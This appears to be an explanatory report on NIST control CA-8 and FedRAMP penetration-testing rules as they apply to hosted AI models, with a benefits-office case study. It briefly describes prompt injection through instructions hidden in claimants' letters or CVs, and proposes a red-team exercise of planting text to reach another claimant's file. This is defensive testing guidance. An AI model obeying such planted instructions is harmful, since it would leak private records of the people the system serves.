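Testers are independent under CA-8(1) if they have no actual or perceived conflict of interest in the development, operation or management of the system. A company that built an agency's gateway therefore couldn't be the gateway's independent tester. A separate team within the agency might qualify.

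A red-team exercise under CA-8(2) also examines how well the organisation defends itself. The team may trick staff by email or telephone, or look over someone's shoulder. NIST says that penetration testing may take place mainly in a laboratory, while red-team exercises can reflect real conditions.

The third enhancement, which tests physical access controls, has little to do with hosted models. An agency has no right to test the doors of the model company's data centre, though it can test those of its own offices.

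### Which systems need penetration tests

A federal agency rates each of its systems by the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause. The rating is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. The agency then adjusts the matching baseline, a process called tailoring.

CA-8 is only in the high baseline, so an agency can run a moderate-impact system without ever conducting a penetration test. The moderate baseline does require the agency to scan the system for vulnerabilities.

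Agencies can go further than the baseline, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages government buildings and purchasing, has done so for years. According to the change record in GSA's *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), the agency once required tests of all its systems. In 2014 it narrowed the rule but still required tests of internet-accessible low- and moderate-impact systems. GSA also decided in 2012 that testers should work on live systems so that results would reflect real risks.

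The Federal Information Security Modernization Act gives NIST the authority to set minimum security requirements for federal systems, including those that contractors run for an agency. The requirements don't cover national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. Private organisations may use the catalogue voluntarily, so CA-8 doesn't bind a shop with a customer-service assistant, or a model company with only private customers, unless a contract requires it.

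### How an assessor checks the control

SP 800-53A, a companion to the catalogue, sets out how assessors check each control (NIST, 2022). They examine documents, interview staff and test the safeguards. For CA-8, an assessor first checks that the organisation has specified which systems to test and how often, then looks for evidence that it tested them at that frequency.

ATO Pathways' *An OSCAL Control* reproduces the statement an assessor has to confirm for CA-8(1), which is that an independent agent or team tests the system or its components. The statement repeats the requirement almost word for word. A contract with an outside firm and a recent test report would probably be enough to confirm it.

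The check doesn't include a minimum number of attacks or a maximum success rate for them. An agency whose testers spend two days on an assistant and find nothing has conducted a penetration test, and so has one whose testers spend three weeks and find ten serious weaknesses. Other controls cover repairing the weaknesses, so an assessor who wants to know whether the system is safe has to read the report, not just confirm that it exists.

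### What FedRAMP adds for cloud services

Federal agencies rent many of their computer services, and it would be wasteful for each agency to examine the same cloud company. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services so that agencies can share the evidence.

FedRAMP used to set the testing frequency, which CA-8 leaves blank. Cloudaware's *CA-8 Penetration Testing (L)(M)(H)* reproduces the earlier wording, which required tests "at least annually" at all three impact levels. A cloud service therefore needed a yearly test even at levels where NIST's baselines required none.

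FedRAMP is giving up most of these fixed values. Companies will instead set their own values and record them for agencies to review. In *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), FedRAMP argues that companies soon treat a minimum requirement as the most they need to do. If a rule requires an action every 30 days, companies plan to do it every 30 days, even if they could do it daily.

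This argument is stronger for automated tasks than for penetration tests. A company that already runs a daily scan loses nothing by reporting it, but each extra penetration test costs money, so a company without a minimum may choose to test less often. The announcement covers "the vast majority" of the fixed values but doesn't list the exceptions, so it is unclear whether the yearly test is one of them.

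FedRAMP still requires yearly assessments, but it has replaced the low, moderate and high levels with certification classes A to D. Under FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the yearly assessment of a Class B service certified through the older Rev5 route must include CA-8. For Classes C and D, it must include CA-8(1) and CA-8(2). The yearly assessment of Class C and D services therefore covers red-team exercises, which are in none of NIST's baselines. Assessors must examine the security measures directly and may not rely only on documents or screenshots.

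A yearly assessment of CA-8 doesn't guarantee a yearly penetration test. If a company can set a two-year testing interval, an assessor could find it on schedule even though its last test was 18 months ago. An agency should therefore check the date of the last test as well as the assessment result.

Rev5 companies have to follow the new assessment rules starting with the first independent assessment they complete after January 1, 2027. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) advises them not to wait to study the rules. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme will accept no new Rev5 certifications after June 11, 2027, and existing ones will remain active until at least December 31, 2028. Under FedRAMP 20x, which replaces Rev5, assessors examine a set of "Key Security Indicators" every year instead of a list of NIST controls. An agency that buys access to a model in 2029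 may therefore receive plenty of security evidence with no mention of CA-8.

### FedRAMP's six routes of attack

FedRAMP's older guide to penetration testing is much more specific than CA-8. FedRAMP (2022) required testers to try six routes, or explain why one didn't apply:

- from outside into the company, by sending deceptive emails to its administrators
- from the internet into the cloud service
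- from a customer's account into the company's management systems
- from one customer's account into another's
- from a mobile app into the service
- from software installed on a customer's computers into the service

To test attacks by one customer on another, the guide requires the company to give the testers two full accounts on the live service. For the attack from the internet, the company must let them past protective devices such as web firewalls to examine the software behind them. Testers of a hosted model could similarly attack it with its input filter off and then on, which would show how much of its resistance came from the filter.

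All six routes go through software or staff. An attacker who plants an instruction in a document doesn't need to use any of them, because the service itself retrieves the document. A tester could include such an attack in the test between customers, but the guide doesn't require it.

The earlier version of CA-8 referred companies to this guide. FedRAMP is removing nearly all its additional guidance from the Rev5 controls, so the guide may stop being binding, but agencies and testers can still use it as a checklist.

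### A federal agency that uses a hosted model

Suppose a federal benefits office builds an assistant that answers claimants' questions. The office's web application searches the claim files and sends each question, with relevant passages, through a gateway to a hosted model. The company that provides the model has a FedRAMP certification and runs its service on another company's certified cloud.

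The office first has to draw the system boundary, which encloses everything that an agency official approves for use and takes responsibility for. FedRAMP describes a certified cloud service as a third-party resource within an agency's own system, so the office must consider the risks of using the model even though it can't inspect or repair the model company's computers.

| Part of the service | Who runs it | Who should test it |
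|---|---|---|
| Web application, document search and gateway | The office | The office's independent testers |
| Keys, spending caps, filter settings and logs | The office, within the options the model company offers | The office's independent testers |
| The model's behaviour inside the assistant | Both | The office's testers, with the model company's permission |
| The endpoint and the servers behind it | The model company | The model company's assessor |
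| The data centre and basic cloud services | The cloud host | The host's assessor |

FedRAMP's older guide follows the same division. It doesn't require a company to retest a certified service that its product runs on, and it forbids testing anyone's property without documented permission.

The office relies on the model company's certification package for the parts it can't test. The package includes a record of the company's security decisions and a summary of the independent assessor's findings. The office still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. FedRAMP complains that many people, even within the government, used to think its approval settled this question for every agency.

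The package may not cover the model's behaviour. An assessor could find that the company's servers are secure and its customers' accounts are properly separated, even though the model obeys an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter. The office should therefore ask the company for detailed red-teaming results and a promise of notice before it changes the model.

Even good results from the company don't replace the office's own tests, because the company tested the model without the office's claim files, instructions or tools.

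### Filling in the blanks

The office might rate its assistant as moderate-impact if it judged that a leak of claimants' medical details would do serious but not catastrophic harm. The moderate baseline doesn't include CA-8, so the office would have to add it. It could do this badly, by committing to test "the public web server" every three years. An assessor could confirm that the office had done those tests even if nobody had ever sent the assistant a hostile document.

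NIST has suggested wording for the frequency of a related control, vulnerability scanning, in AI systems. NIST (2026) proposes scans at deployment, "after significant AI model or pipeline changes", and at intervals that depend on the risk. The office could adapt this for CA-8:

- **How often:** before launch, at least once a year, and after any significant change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its sources of documents.
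- **What:** the claims assistant, including its web application, gateway, document search and tools, and the hosted model as people reach it through the assistant.

The office should also define "significant". If the model company releases small updates every month, the office can't afford a full penetration test for each one. It could repeat a fixed set of automated attacks after a small update and bring back its testers when the company replaces the model.

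If the office adds CA-8(2), it also has to specify a red-team exercise. A useful one would have a tester pose as a claimant, plant text in an uploaded letter, and try to obtain another claimant's file. The exercise would show whether the attempt works and whether the office's staff notice it.

### What CA-8 leaves unsaid about model behaviour

CA-8 and its discussion do not mention models, prompts or generated answers. The discussion refers to hardware, software and firmware (the basic software built into a device). Because an agency chooses which components to test, it could argue that testing the network and the web application is enough to meet the control.

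The wording of CA-8 doesn't exclude AI models, and there is a good argument for testing them. An AI application is software, and NIST wants testers to imitate the methods that adversaries are likely to use. An agency that lets a model read letters from the public should expect prompt injection. If the agency leaves prompt injection out of the rules of engagement, it is ignoring NIST's advice, even if it has met the control's literal requirements.

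The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* links the control to more than 60 attack techniques. Several apply directly to hosted AI services, including using valid accounts, stealing access tokens and collecting passwords left in files. None involves manipulating a model through its inputs. This gap reflects the list's source more than the scope of CA-8, because the techniques come from an old edition of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary intrusions, and not from ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

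The three-stage method is also harder to apply to a hosted model. The office can give its testers full knowledge of its own application, but not the model's parameters or training data. Even the model company, which has both, can't read the parameters and list the instructions that the model will wrongly follow. The testers have to find many weaknesses by trying attacks, so the second and third stages largely merge.

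In the third stage, testers determine whether an attacker can exploit a weakness. In ordinary software, one successful demonstration is usually enough to show this. In a generative AI service, however, a planted instruction may work in one try out of 50, and CA-8 gives no guidance on whether that counts as exploitable, how many tries the testers should make, or what success rate an agency may accept. The agency should settle these points in the rules of engagement, before it knows the results.

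A penetration test isn't designed to find failures that involve no attacker. For example, the assistant may give an honest claimant the wrong deadline, which could cost the claimant money. The office needs separate tests of accuracy, which Article 15 requires but CA-8 doesn't.

### NIST's project to adapt the controls to AI

NIST is trying to fill some of these gaps with control overlays. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says that an overlay can select controls, change them, add guidance and set the values they leave open. An overlay for generative AI could therefore recommend how often to conduct the tests in CA-8 and state that they should include prompt injection.

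NIST announced the project on August 14, 2025, with a concept paper and a plan for several overlays (NIST, 2025). It decided to write them after hearing from participants at a workshop on AI and cybersecurity, according to *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. The proposed overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

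In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast or classify. One of its two examples is a program that reads job applicants' CVs and predicts which candidates will succeed. In the outline, NIST assumes that the organisation rates its AI system as moderate-impact and has already put the moderate baseline in place. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and may change it.

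The moderate baseline doesn't include CA-8, so the overlay has to add it to cover penetration testing. The outline lists CA-8 among the additional controls that NIST proposes to include, along with SA-11(5), under which an organisation requires the developer of a system to conduct penetration tests. If NIST keeps both, the overlay would recommend tests by the organisation and by the developer for systems that would not be penetration tested under the baseline alone.

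The outline's list does not include CA-8(1), the enhancement that requires independent testers, so an organisation that followed the outline exactly could use testers who had helped to build the system. NIST describes the list as incomplete, so it may add the enhancement later. It has not yet written guidance for CA-8 itself, and the outline gives only the control's name.

The overlays won't impose new duties by themselves. NIST expects each organisation to adapt the controls and apply them as needed. The overlays' main effect may be to make it harder for an agency to defend skipping penetration testing after NIST has recommended it.

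Some of the outline's advice won't carry over to generative models. It recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programs detect SQL injection. This can work for a predictive system that reads sensor measurements, but not for a language model, which has to accept ordinary sentences.

NIST planned to publish drafts of the introductory volume and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On October 20, 2026, the project's web page still listed the January outline and no later draft. The benefits office has no generative AI overlay to follow yet, so it has to adapt CA-8 on its own.

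The project also changed its name that day, from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of September 29, 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Documents NIST had already published keep their old wording. The overlays still cover chatbots and programs that sort CVs, and the new name doesn't refer to machines far more capable than people, the usual meaning of "superintelligence".

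### CA-8 and Article 15 compared

The EU AI Act treats CV-screening programs like the one in NIST's outline as high-risk. A company that sold such a program to a US agency and to European employers might want one test to meet both CA-8 and the Act. Open Security Architecture links CA-8 to Articles 15(5) and 55 of the Act, but these links show only that the rules cover related subjects.

A penetration test under CA-8 could provide good evidence for Article 15 if the testers tried to change applicants' scores with instructions hidden in CVs. A test of the web server alone wouldn't cover most of the attacks named in paragraph 5. The company could meet Article 15 with tests by its own staff, but those wouldn't satisfy an agency that had adopted CA-8(1). The company would save money by planning a single test in which independent testers attack both the software and the model and report the results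 for each.

| | CA-8 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Part of the minimum requirements for high-impact federal systems; voluntary elsewhere unless a contract or another rule requires it | Binding law with fines, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Who is bound | Federal agencies, including for systems that contractors run for them, but generally not for national security systems | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market |
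| Object | Any systems or components that the organisation names | The high-risk AI system, including its accuracy and robustness |
| Named attacks | None specific to AI | Data and model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws |
| Is testing explicit? | Yes, penetration testing | No; Article 9 requires testing but doesn't specify penetration tests |
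| Independence | Required by CA-8(1), which is in the high baseline | Not required by Article 15; providers assess most systems themselves |
| Frequency | The organisation decides | No fixed interval, but the system must perform consistently throughout its life |
| Evidence | Proof that the organisation tested the named systems as often as it promised | Technical documentation, including signed and dated test reports |
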